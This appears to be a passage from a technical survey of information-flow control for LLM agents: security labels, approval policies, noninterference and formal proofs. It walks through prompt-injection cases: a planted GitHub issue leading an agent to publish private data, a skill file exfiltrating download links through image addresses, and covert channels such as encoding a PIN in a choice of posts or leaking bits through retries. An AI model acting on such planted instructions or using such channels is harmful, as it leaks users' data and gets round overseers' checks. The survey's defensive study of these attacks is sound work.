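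Completion varied widely between tasks, and on the Slack tasks it fell to 22% with the first screener and 33% with the second. Many of these tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on it, so the untrusted label is correct and a better estimate would not remove it. RTBAS also skipped every suspicious call in this test, whereas a real user could have approved some of them.

A separate test of 37 tasks with private data measured the screeners' accuracy more directly. One screener gave tool calls exactly the correct label 57% of the time, and the other did so 70% of the time. Assuming that every call leaked all the private data in the conversation gave the correct label 56.7% of the time, so the weaker screener was barely more accurate than that assumption. The screeners did reduce needless confirmations, from 30% of cases when the agent always asked to 8% and 16% with RTBAS.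 On AgentDojo's banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the running time and cost.

### Measuring influence without removing anything

Other methods let the model read everything and then estimate which sources affected its output. This avoids a second run but makes mistakes more dangerous, because if the method misses a source, restricted data can leave with a label that is too permissive.

Štorek and colleagues' method estimates, in bits, how much a small change to a passage would shift the model's output. In their example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The planted text contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the company's hiring criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that, under certain mathematical assumptions, the measure does not underestimate influence for small changes around a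 given prompt.

The method considers only small changes, so it can miss real influences when a model is almost certain of its output. Slightly altering the passage that decided the output may then change almost nothing. Xu and colleagues tested their own implementation of the method, with its threshold set to miss 5% of real influences overall. All the misses fell among the fifth of outputs about which the model was most confident, where the method missed 27.4% of real influences.

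Sightline, a tool built by Xu and colleagues, relies on attention instead. They prove that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, a small change to one passage can affect later text only through attention to that passage. Sightline could therefore safely drop the label of any passage the model gave no attention. But models give at least a little attention to everything, and the researchers also prove that a passage given only faint attention can still affect the output. Sightline therefore learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used a passage, and sets its threshold to keep the rate of missed influences below a chosen level.

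On 120 steps from AgentDojo runs under attack, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels while missing 3.9% of real influences. The best competing method removed 38.3%, and none of the others, including a version of RTBAS's attention signal, removed more than 15.7%. When the researchers combined Sightline with a rule that blocked consequential calls that carried an untrusted label, none of 34 attack calls got through.

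This is the best result so far for this approach, but half of the unnecessary labels remain. The limit on missed influences is also an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold. The 34 attack calls came from an existing benchmark, and their planted instructions were not written to fool Sightline. An attacker who knows how the tool works could look for text that steers the model while drawing little attention.

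## Deciding from labels which calls need approval

Labels describe a tool call, and a policy sets the condition they must meet for the call to run. If the labels don't meet the condition, the software blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. Calls without consequences, such as a search of Alex's own mailbox, need no policy.

### Trusted action and permitted flow

Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues later named trusted action and permitted flow.

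Trusted action permits a call only if the model chose it in a context free of untrusted data. Each label here is a pair, with one part for integrity and one for confidentiality. If ℓ₀ is the label of the choice of tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments, the policy requires

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, any confidentiality).

A single untrusted argument therefore makes the call fail. Kolluri and colleagues use a looser version that covers only the choice of tool and the arguments that need to be trusted. An agent could then send a summary of an untrusted web page, as long as the page did not influence the choice of recipient or the decision to send. The looser version helps only agents that label each argument separately. In the basic loop, everything the model writes has the context label, so both versions give the same result.

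An agent's choice of tool can be untrusted even when the tool's name is genuine. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers an agent that picks a name from a trusted list because text that an attacker can edit led it to.

Permitted flow applies to calls that send data out. Let S be the set of people who may read the data and R the set of people who can read what arrives at the sink. The policy permits the call only if

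R ⊆ S,

which means that everyone who can observe the sink may read the data. In the notation for labels, this is S ⊑ R. For an email, Costa and colleagues take R to be the recipients, and for a group chat, the participants. When Alex's assistant drafts the reply to Marco, S is {Alex} and R contains Marco, so the call fails.

Both policies have precursors that long predate language models. *SPA* (2026) traces the rule about readers to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data away from unauthorized destinations. It traces the rule about trust to the Biba model, which keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that require reliable inputs.

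Some tools complicate the check because they read and send data in a single call. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company. Before the call, the context may contain nothing confidential, so the call would pass a check of the context's current label. The software would detect the confidential data only after the email had been sent. Their system, APPA, therefore joins the context label with the expected label of the tool's result and checks the combined label before running the call.

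### Requiring one policy, either or both

Permitted flow alone does not stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage. Even a hijacked agent cannot release data to people outside the set of permitted readers. An attacker can still steer the agent as long as no data reaches those people. Permitted flow would not have protected OpenAI's vending machine agent, because selling an expensive item for 50 cents discloses nothing.

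Used alone, the trusted action policy stops outsiders from steering the agent but doesn't restrict who receives the data. If Alex's company labels mail from colleagues as trusted, the policy lets the assistant send Marco the sales figures.

A designer can require one policy, accept either, or insist on both, and can choose differently for each tool. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential actions in general. For tools that send data out, they accept either policy. The choice matters most when one policy passes and the other fails, as in the middle two rows of this table:

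| Message from Alex's assistant | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either is enough | If both must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting note to Priya at the start of a session | Passes | Passes | Send | Send |
| Sales figures to Marco, after reading only colleagues' mail | Passes | Fails | Send | Ask |
| Message to Priya, after reading a public web page | Fails | Passes | Send | Ask |
| Sales figures to a stranger, after reading the stranger's email | Fails | Fails | Ask | Ask |

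Costa and colleagues justify the "send" in the second row by assuming that a disclosure from a trusted context is intentional. That would be reasonable if Alex had asked the assistant to give Marco the figures, but Alex only asked it to deal with unanswered emails, and the model decided what to include. Allowing a call that satisfies either policy therefore protects against attackers but not against the model's own mistakes about what to disclose.

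In the third row, the web page could contain an instruction to send Priya a false statement. No secret would leak, because anyone may read the page, but Priya would receive a message dictated by an outsider. Costa and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested FIDES and simpler agents on AgentDojo. Their policies allowed Slack messages from untrusted contexts if the messages contained no web addresses and disclosed nothing confidential. AgentDojo's scoring counted some of these messages as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues did not, because their policies permitted them. Their count of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though attackers could still influence messages.

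Requiring both policies would catch both cases. But once the agent had read one untrusted item, it would have to request approval for every later message, including harmless ones.

### A policy for posting to a Teams channel

Microsoft has published a sample policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. It accepts either condition, and the software works through it in order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the post.
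2. Otherwise, get the list of channel members and remove everyone who may read the content. If nobody is left, allow the post.
3. If anyone is left, ask the user, and list the people to whom the post would newly reveal the content.
4. If the software cannot compute the list of remaining people, deny the post.

Microsoft's example is a message announcing that a new model will come out on Friday. The context is untrusted, and only two people are permitted to read the message. The agent can post without asking in a channel with only those two members. If the channel has a third member, the user receives an approval request that identifies that person. This is more useful than a general request to approve a Teams message, because the user knows what to check. The sample identifies people by ID numbers, which a finished product would need to replace with names.

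The user can approve any disclosure that reaches the third step, so the policy never refuses one outright. The software denies a call only when it lacks the information to decide. A failed membership lookup must therefore not return an empty list, because the software would find no unauthorized members and allow the post.

The first step creates a larger gap. Suppose the assistant has read Priya's email and posts the sales figures in a channel that includes Marco. If Priya's email counts as trusted, the software allows the post without checking the channel's members. Microsoft calls this exception robust declassification, meaning that only a trusted context may release data beyond its permitted readers. The same Microsoft post presents the reply to Marco as a leak that information-flow control catches, but under the sample policy, the software would catch it only if something in the context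 were untrusted. A company that worries about accidental disclosure could delete the first step, leaving permitted flow as the only condition.

### A public issue and a private repository

The attack on coding assistants that publishes private GitHub data violates both policies. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, first reported it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The company set up a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories under the same user. It then posted an issue in the public repository with instructions to gather information about the project's author.

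The user only asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a public pull request (a proposed code change). The published details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The program running the agent requested approval for each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

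With labels, the user's request leaves the context trusted and public. Reading the issue makes the context untrusted, because anyone can post one, and reading the private repository makes it private. When the agent proposes the pull request, the call fails the trusted action policy because of the issue. It also fails the permitted flow policy, because the pull request would put private data in a public repository. The software would therefore stop the call or ask the user, even if the designer requires a call to pass only one of the two policies.

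Willison's short comment, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. A policy that lets a call through if it meets either condition, trusted action or permitted flow, requires approval only when all three are present. A call meets the first condition if there is no untrusted text, and the second if there is no private data or no outside reader.

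Invariant Labs proposed a simpler rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. This rule needs no labels and would have stopped the attack, but it also prevents an agent from comparing two public repositories, which have nothing to leak. Microsoft says its labels let an agent finish tasks without approval when it works only with public repositories or only with private ones.

Two private repositories can have different collaborators, however, so the label "private" alone does not show whether data may move between them. The documentation for GitHub's labeling code on pkg.go.dev treats "private" as a placeholder for the actual readers, whom the agent's software looks up when data is about to leave. The documentation also labels issue text as untrusted even in private repositories, whereas Microsoft describes issues there as trusted. If satisfying either policy is enough, this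 difference hardly matters for a comment in the same private repository, because the same people can read both the issue and the comment. If both policies must hold, the agent would need approval under GitHub's labels for every comment it writes after reading an issue.

A designer can also give each tool a policy that matches the harm it could do. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) does this for an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The tool that posts comments accepts only public data, and the tool that writes files refuses to run in an untrusted context. In the example, a bug report falsely claims that the user has authorized access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read a settings file that may contain passwords and post the contents as a comment.

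The agent can read the file without asking for approval, because reading it sends nothing out, but the context is then labeled private. When the agent tries to post the comment, the software blocks the call and shows the user which tool and label caused the problem. If the planted text had told the agent to overwrite a file, the file-writing tool's policy would have blocked the call. But if the comment tool's only policy were a limit on confidentiality, a stranger could still make the agent post a misleading comment that revealed nothing private.

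### The message an agent sends to its own user

Copilot Cowork's exemption for messages to its own user is a harder test. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the planted instructions took up five of the 81 lines in a skill file, which contains directions a user uploads to teach the agent a task. The instructions were to get download links that work for anyone who has them and put those links in the addresses of outside images in a Teams message to the user.

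Any policy based on labels would need download links to be labeled correctly. A download link contains none of the file's text, but anyone who has it can get the whole file, so it must have the same permitted readers as the file. If the tool that creates links labeled them as public, an agent could send them anywhere without violating permitted flow.

Suppose the links are correctly labeled and only Alex may read the files. If the designer assumes that only Alex can read a message addressed to Alex, then R and S are both {Alex}, and the permitted flow check passes. The software sends the message without asking and repeats the original mistake. Microsoft suggests treating links that load content from unapproved hosts as public channels. R then includes everyone, the check fails, and the software can warn Alex in the approval request that the message would reveal the files to an outside website.

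Whether trusted action fails depends on how the skill file is labeled. PromptArmor describes such a file as untrusted data in a trusted context. Alex found it online but chose to install it. According to PromptArmor's guide, Cowork automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive and decides when to use them. Software that trusts Alex's own files would probably trust this one too.

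Labeling all skills as untrusted would be safer but would defeat much of their purpose, because a skill exists to direct the agent, and every consequential action after the agent read one would need approval. Kolluri and colleagues' system is not meant to stop attacks from inside trusted sources, such as a malicious tool description. Microsoft's Agent Framework, the toolkit used in the issue-sorting example, treats results from unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so a skill loaded through an unlabeled tool would pass both policies.

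The table below works out each combination from the definitions. It is an analysis, not the result of an experiment on Cowork.

| Message to Alex | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either is enough | If both must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack; designer counts only Alex as a reader; skill trusted | Passes | Passes | Sends and leaks | Sends and leaks |
| Attack; designer counts only Alex as a reader; skill untrusted | Fails | Passes | Sends and leaks | Asks |
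| Attack; designer counts outside images as public; skill trusted | Passes | Fails | Sends and leaks | Asks |
| Attack; designer counts outside images as public; skill untrusted | Fails | Fails | Asks | Asks |
| Attack with all outside content removed; skill trusted | Passes | Passes | Sends safely | Sends safely |
| Harmless text summary that draws on a stranger's email | Fails | Passes | Sends safely | Asks needlessly |

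The third row shows that the message can still go out when the images are described correctly. This happens if the policy accepts a trusted context in place of permitted flow, as the sample policy for Teams does. To prevent it, the designer would have to require permitted flow for every message that loads outside content, even when the context is trusted.

Requiring both policies stops the attack in three of the first four rows, but it also delays the harmless summary. Most people's mail includes messages from outside, so Alex would have to approve the summary every morning, an inconvenience the exemption avoided.

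Removing the outside content is a better remedy. Before sending the message, the software would delete images and links that point to unapproved hosts, or convert the whole message to plain text. Only Alex could then observe what the message contains, so permitted flow would correctly let it through without a request. This step has to happen outside the model, after the message is written, because a planted instruction could make the model skip it. Plain text is safer because formatted messages can load fonts and backgrounds as well as images, and a filter has to recognize every such route. However, Alex would lose pictures and some useful links.

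Removing outside content protects confidentiality but not integrity. A planted instruction could still put a false payment deadline in Alex's summary. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, but note that designers can check them too. APPA checks them. Kravchenko and colleagues compared it with a version of FIDES that they configured not to check what passes from the agent's memory to the user. In tests that planted text in the memory and used prompts encouraging agents to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded against that version and none succeeded against APPA.

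Under ordinary prompts, however, APPA completed only 71 of 150 memory tasks, while the unchecked version completed all 150. This suggests that checking everything an agent tells its user can block a lot of useful work. The researchers chose the FIDES settings themselves, so the comparison does not show how other settings would perform.

### Finding out who can observe a sink

Checking only the stated destination would miss the images in Alex's message. *Environment Steering* (2026), which describes another data-flow system, advises policy writers to "always guard the destination, never the content" and to avoid rules that search outgoing text for a known secret. A paraphrase would defeat such rules anyway. But the address of an outside image is a destination even though it appears in the body of the message, and software can find such addresses without recognizing any secrets.

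Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter test, under which a field in a tool call counts as harmless data only if the developer can show that the receiving program does nothing with it. A field fails if it can trigger a bot, an automatic request to another service or a program that displays formatted content. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro's system let no unauthorized call through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. The totals do not show how many of the other 169 failed because the checks were too strict.

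Developers can also test who observes a sink. *Silent Egress* (2026) detects leaks by recording network traffic instead of reading the agent's output, because the output may look harmless while a tool call sends data elsewhere. A developer could similarly open test messages in Outlook and Teams and record which servers the programs contact, since the owners of those servers belong in R.

The same reasoning applies to searches of the public web, which Microsoft suggests allowing automatically only when all their arguments are public.

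If S leaves out someone who may read the data, the agent asks for approval needlessly. This can happen when Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, since someone may have shared it more widely. If R leaves out someone who can observe the sink, the data can leak. An address that forwards mail to forty people has forty readers, even though the message shows only one recipient. The Teams policy checks a channel's current members, so it misses anyone who joins later and reads the history. When in doubt, a designer should therefore assume that fewer people may read the data and that more people can observe the sink.

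Permitted flow is better than a recipient rule only if R includes everyone who can observe the sink. For a plain-text reply to Marco, the address line is usually enough to identify those people, and the policy catches a leak that a rule allowing all messages to colleagues would miss. For a message with an outside image, software that relies on the address line will make the same mistake as Cowork's exemption, even if its labels are accurate.

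## What noninterference guarantees and why agents settle for less

Permitted flow checks the data in a message, but people can also learn from whether the agent sends it. Suppose Alex's assistant can see Alex's bank balance and sends a charity a standard greeting card only if the balance is above $10,000. The card contains no confidential data, so it passes the check, but anyone at the charity who knows the rule learns something about Alex's finances whether or not the card arrives.

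Only some formal guarantees rule out leaks of this kind. When an agent acts without asking for approval, its user depends on whichever guarantee the software enforces.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the strict guarantee, noninterference, for systems in which several users issue commands and each sees some output. In the definition, as restated in Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference*, group G does not interfere with group H if removing G's commands from any sequence of commands would change nothing that H can observe. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, noninterference later gave military systems with several levels of secrecy a formal foundation.

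For a single program, researchers usually compare two runs that start with different secrets. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, survey work that uses this form. Write s₁ ∼ s₂ if two states contain the same public data, so that an outsider cannot tell them apart. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for every pair of starting states,

s₁ ∼ s₂ implies P(s₁) ∼ P(s₂).

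Under noninterference, changing only the secrets must not change anything an outsider can see. Suppose Alex has $900 in one starting state and $90,000 in the other, and everything else is the same. A program that calculates interest and saves the result in a private file satisfies noninterference, because outsiders see nothing in either case. A program that emails the balance to a stranger violates it, because the two emails differ. The greeting card program also violates it, because it sends a card in one case and nothing in the other.

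The same definition works for integrity, with untrusted data in place of secrets and trusted results in place of public ones. Changing a stranger's email must not change any trusted result. But Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can also damage integrity without outside influence, by computing something incorrectly. For example, the assistant might misread Alex's request and delete the wrong folder.

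### Explicit and implicit flows

An email that quotes Alex's balance is an explicit flow, because the program copies the secret into it. The greeting card is an implicit flow, since the secret affects only whether the program sends it.

Software that monitors a running program can catch simple implicit flows by labeling the program's current position as well as its data. When the program branches on the balance, the monitor treats everything inside that branch as secret. It would block the card, because sending it is a public action inside a secret branch.

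A slightly longer program gets around this monitor. It is adapted from an example in Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*:

```
flag = true
rich = true
if balance > 10000 then flag = false
if flag then rich = false
if rich then send card
```

Both variables start out public. The monitor labels a variable secret if the program changes it inside a secret branch.

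| Line | Balance above $10,000 | Balance of $10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `flag` becomes false and secret | Skipped; `flag` stays true and public |
| 4 | Skipped; `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| 5 | Sends the card | Sends nothing |

By the last line, `rich` reveals whether the balance is above $10,000, but its label is public in both runs, so the monitor allows the card. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would have changed `rich`, so the monitor never labels it secret. Garby and colleagues credit Fenton with describing this problem in 1974 and Denning with rewriting it as conventional program code.

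As Sabelfeld and Myers explain, confidentiality depends on all the paths a program could take, and a monitor observes only one. A compiler can examine both branches before the program runs. An ordinary agent loop can't be checked this way, because no code lists what the model would have done if the balance had been different.

A monitor can instead keep the secret label for the rest of the run, but this causes label creep. Another option is to stop the program when it tries to change public data inside a secret branch. In the example, a run with a high balance would then stop at line 3, and the charity would not receive a card in either case. Someone who noticed the program had stopped could still infer that the balance was high, but the program could not leak more.

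### The cost for an agent

In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads the whole context before choosing each tool call. Once the context includes Alex's balance, the balance could affect any later call. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean forbidding any tool that may write public data from running after any tool that may have read a secret.

This restriction would apply whatever the call contained. After checking the balance, the assistant could not look up train times on a public website or send the charity a card, even if Alex had asked for the card regardless of the balance. Permitted flow already requires approval to send text that the model wrote in a secret context to a recipient who may not read the secret. Noninterference would also restrict sending a stored public document, because the decision to send it comes from the same context.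 If the software asked for approval instead of blocking these calls, it would have to ask before almost every public action once the assistant had opened one private file.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, measured how much strict enforcement can reduce task completion, although their policy mainly concerned integrity. Their system, ELBA, keeps a label for everything the agent has read and lowers the agent's privileges to match the least trusted source. They tested it on simulated Slack tasks and forced any part of the agent that read a planted instruction to obey it. With the policy on, ELBA resisted the attack in all 735 runs for each of four models, but it completed only 294 to 351 of the tasks. With the policy off, it completed 494 to 558, but 114 to 310 attacks succeeded.

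### Explicit secrecy

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, provides a more permissive guarantee called explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, defined it to capture what taint tracking achieves. The definition amounts to a test:

1. Run the program and record what it does with data, such as copying, adding and sending. Leave out the tests that determined which operations it performed.
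2. Apply the same operations to another starting state that has the same public data but different secrets.
3. Compare the public results. If they differ for any such state, the program fails.

If g stands for the operations recorded in a run from state d₁, the condition is that for every state d₂,

d₁ ∼ d₂ implies g(d₁) ∼ g(d₂).

Under noninterference, the program's path can differ from state to state, while explicit secrecy fixes it to the recorded path. Explicit secrecy therefore does not cover information revealed by which path the program takes.

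Suppose the recorded run starts with a balance of $90,000, and the other state has a balance of $900. If the program emails the balance, the recorded operation is "send the balance". In the other state it sends $900 instead of $90,000, so the program fails. If the program sends the greeting card, the recorded operation is "send the standard card". It sends an identical card in the other state, so the program passes. A real run with $900 would have sent nothing, but the test doesn't check that.

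Explicit secrecy is easier for agents to satisfy in practice than noninterference, but a program can satisfy noninterference and still fail explicit secrecy. Schoepe and colleagues describe a program that outputs a secret number if it is zero and otherwise outputs the constant zero. Outsiders always see zero, so the program satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because the operation recorded when the secret is zero, "output the secret", would give a different result for any other secret. Taint trackers would also reject this harmless program.

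### What the choice of calls can reveal

Schoepe and colleagues prove that a program with explicit secrecy can reveal secrets only through its control flow, which is how it decides which operations to perform. For an agent, those decisions are which tools to call and in what order. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of calls may learn a limited amount. Their guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the timing of calls or the length of network packets.

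The amount of information leaked depends on how often the agent makes such a choice and who influences it. Suppose an agent can post either of two stored public notices. Each choice can reveal one bit, so 14 posts are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values (14 bits can represent 16,384). Alex's assistant would have no reason to do this on its own, but an attacker could plant an instruction to write the PIN in binary and post one notice for each 1 and the other for each 0. Every notice is public, so a check of its contents would find nothing wrong.

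Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe when an attacker controls the code. Prompt injection can give an attacker similar influence over an agent's decisions. If permitted flow is the only condition, a hijacked agent could send a coded message of this kind without approval. Requiring trusted action as well would prevent this, because the agent could not choose the posts after reading untrusted text. It would not prevent an accidental leak that results from Alex's own instructions, such as the greeting card.

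The definition also depends on where a designer draws the line between data and control. Schoepe and colleagues show that the guarantee becomes meaningless if everything is treated as control and becomes a form of noninterference if everything is treated as data. The line is hard to draw for a language model because the text in its context is both the data it works on and the basis for its next action.

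Costa and colleagues defend explicit secrecy as a practical compromise, used in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a tool that tracks private data on phones. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, in *We are Family*, propose a framework for enforcement that falls between taint tracking and full control of implicit flows. For an office assistant, it may be acceptable if a harmless action occasionally leaks a bit of information. The leak is much less acceptable if an outsider can make the agent repeat the action or if a single bit is sensitive, such as whether a patient has a disease.

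### Separate conversations in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues show that an agent can satisfy a form of noninterference and still act publicly after reading a secret, provided it keeps the secret in a separate conversation. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. Programs in LLMbda can copy and erase conversations with a model, and every value and conversation has a label.

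The language has four basic operations on conversations:

- `send` adds a message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
- `recv` gets a reply from the model. The reply may be ordinary data or program code, and anything it computes is at least as restricted as the conversation.
- `fork` saves the conversation, runs part of the program, and then restores the saved version. The program keeps the result of that part, with its label.
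- `clear` empties the conversation. The conversation's label can then fall, because the model no longer receives the old text.

One of their examples extracts postcodes from three addresses. The program gives the model a description of the British postcode format once and then makes a fork for each address. Each fork inherits the description but doesn't contain the other addresses.

Combining `fork` and `clear` isolates a secret. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to check whether the bank balance will cover the rent and then look up train times. The program forks the conversation, clears the fork, and asks the model there to compare the balance with the rent. The answer is secret, but when the fork ends, the program restores the main conversation, which never contained the balance and is still public. The model can then search for trains without approval, because the balance could not have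 influenced its choice.

If the program adds the secret answer to the main conversation, that conversation becomes secret too, and the model can no longer choose public actions. So separate conversations help only when the public action does not depend on the secret. The greeting card is still forbidden because its purpose depends on the balance.

LLMbda also prevents the leak through a skipped branch. In one test, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. It then checks a secret and, only if the secret is true, tells the model to set x to true. Then it asks for the value of x. The interpreter, the software that runs LLMbda programs, stops the program when it tries to send the conditional message. Otherwise, the conversation would become secret if the secret were true but stay public if it were false, and the model's answer would reveal which had happened.

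### Comparing probabilities

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt because software usually chooses its words partly at random, so different outputs do not prove that a secret caused the difference. LLMbda's guarantee therefore compares how likely each public result is under different secrets.

The guarantee must also account for runs that never finish because the program loops forever or a policy check stops it. LLMbda's guarantee is termination-insensitive, so a secret may affect whether a run finishes but not otherwise change what an outsider sees. Garby and colleagues note that almost all security guarantees of this kind make the same allowance.

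For two different secrets, let μ(r) and ν(r) be the probabilities of a public result r. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the remainder representing runs that do not finish. The definition requires a third set of probabilities, ω, that also adds up to at most 1 and satisfies

μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r)

for every r. This means that any difference between the two sets could disappear if more runs finished. To check this, take the larger of the two probabilities for each result and add them up. The total must not exceed 1.

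Suppose an agent ends each public notice with one of two phrases. The table gives its behavior with a low balance and two possible behaviors with a high balance.

| Balance and behavior | "Regards" | "Best wishes" | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low balance | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| High balance, with some runs stopped | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| High balance, with a different preference | 90% | 10% | 0% |

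The larger values for the low balance and the high balance in the middle row are 50% and 50%, which add up to 100%, so this difference is allowed. For the low balance and the last row, the larger values are 90% and 50%, which add up to 140%. This violates the guarantee, because someone who saw enough notices could infer the balance from the phrases alone.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found this gives the wrong definition. In the example, it would reject the middle row because all the finished runs end with "Regards", even though the secret's only effect is to stop some runs.

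The leak that the guarantee allows has a proven limit. The statistical distance between the two sets of results (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities) cannot exceed the average chance that a run fails to finish. For the low balance and the middle row, the distance and the average chance are both 25%. If every run finishes, the two sets of results must have identical probabilities.

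Garby and colleagues call this guarantee termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. They found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same condition in 2011 for a simpler language, whose programs make random choices but do not call language models.

### What the Lean proof covers

The main theorem is that every LLMbda program satisfies this guarantee for an observer at any label. It covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, whatever they contain, so even a fully hijacked model cannot write LLMbda code that violates the guarantee.

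The proof uses an imaginary version of the language that replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as the computation's label becomes too restrictive for the observer. This version gives the same probabilities whatever the secrets are, because it never uses the secrets in anything the observer can see. It also assigns each visible result at least as much probability as the real language does. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω in the definition.

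Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument. Garby and colleagues also wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean and proved that its results have the probabilities the theory predicts. The proof therefore applies to the software that runs the agent, not just to a simplified description of it. By contrast, the guarantee for FIDES covers one kind of agent loop and assumes the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

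LLMbda also has a construct for endorsing untrusted data, and a companion theorem shows that using it cannot release secrets. The language is practical enough that the researchers used it to build an agent for simulated banking tasks.

### Leaks in CaMeL and gaps in FIDES

Garby and colleagues compare LLMbda with FIDES and with CaMeL, an agent by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. In CaMeL, a planner writes a program for the user's task before seeing any untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels. CaMeL has no formal proof of noninterference, and its creators call work on such a proof a "crucial direction" for the future.

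The program with `flag` and `rich` gets past CaMeL's interpreter, which raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted.

Another leak comes from the code around the interpreter. If a program fails, ordinary Python code prompts the model to try again, and the labels are reset. A secret can affect whether a policy check stops an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one bit. LLMbda's guarantee would also allow a single leak of this kind, but CaMeL's retry loop can repeat it. One attempt could test whether Alex's balance is above $50,000, and the next could test a higher or lower amount depending on the result. Seventeen attempts would be enough to find any whole-dollar balance below $100,000.

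CaMeL also censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but it has no formal guarantee that nothing leaks. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program, so restrictions from a failed attempt carry over to the next. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that a guarantee covers the whole agent only if the checked language includes the retry logic and other code around the model.

An attacker can exploit these flaws in CaMeL's label tracking only if the program has the right structure, which is hard to arrange when the planner writes the program without reading untrusted text.

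The designers of FIDES openly made a compromise. FIDES does not track secrets through the choice of actions, and it has an option, which they left off in their tests, to let through values from a small set, such as yes-or-no answers. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run cannot tell whether such a value was a harmless exception or a leak. They also argue that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are for a language model.

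### What the proofs assume

The proofs do not show that an agent's labels are correct. Garby and colleagues say developers must label sources correctly and put a check at every sensitive sink.

All data entering or leaving the agent must also pass through those checks, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. A single tool that sends data without a check is enough to break the protection. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that LLMbda assumes all data sources are inside the program. Their banking agent's tools are functions written in LLMbda, but a real agent would use a bank's own systems, which the proof does not cover.

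The tools must therefore behave as described. FIDES relies on a list of the data that each tool may read and change. If a calendar tool also emails every guest when the agent edits a private note, and its description doesn't mention this, the agent could leak the note even if the proof is correct.

LLMbda also assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current conversation. If a model service remembered earlier conversations, a secret could influence a reply even after the program had cleared the conversation. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the messages between the agent and the model, so a company that wants to hide its data from the model's provider needs separate protection.

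Sabelfeld and Myers stress that any claim of confidentiality depends on what an attacker can observe. LLMbda's theorem compares the results of runs but not how long they take, so it does not rule out an agent that replies more slowly when Alex's balance is high. It also does not limit what an outsider could learn from many separate runs. If a policy check stopped a scheduled task only on days when the balance was high, anyone who could see whether the task had finished would learn one bit about the balance every day.

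## Declassification and endorsement, the permitted exceptions

Alex's assistant could not do its job if it strictly enforced noninterference. Sending a client a report based on confidential files, as Alex might ask, requires declassification, a deliberate decision to let confidential data reach people its label excludes. If Alex asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in a supplier's email, an outsider's text has to affect what the agent does. This requires endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, which the agent cannot do without acting on the contents of a web page.

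Ordinary programs make exceptions of this kind too. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, mention a program that publishes the average salary from a confidential database, which reveals a little about everyone's pay. A login page that rejects a password also reveals that the guess was wrong. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, note that a program loses noninterference once it can make such exceptions. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that limit how a program may use these exceptions.

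### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands classify the definitions that researchers had proposed by four questions: what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that answers only one of them leaves gaps, as these examples for Alex's assistant show:

| Question | Example of a rule | What the rule would still allow |
|---|---|---|
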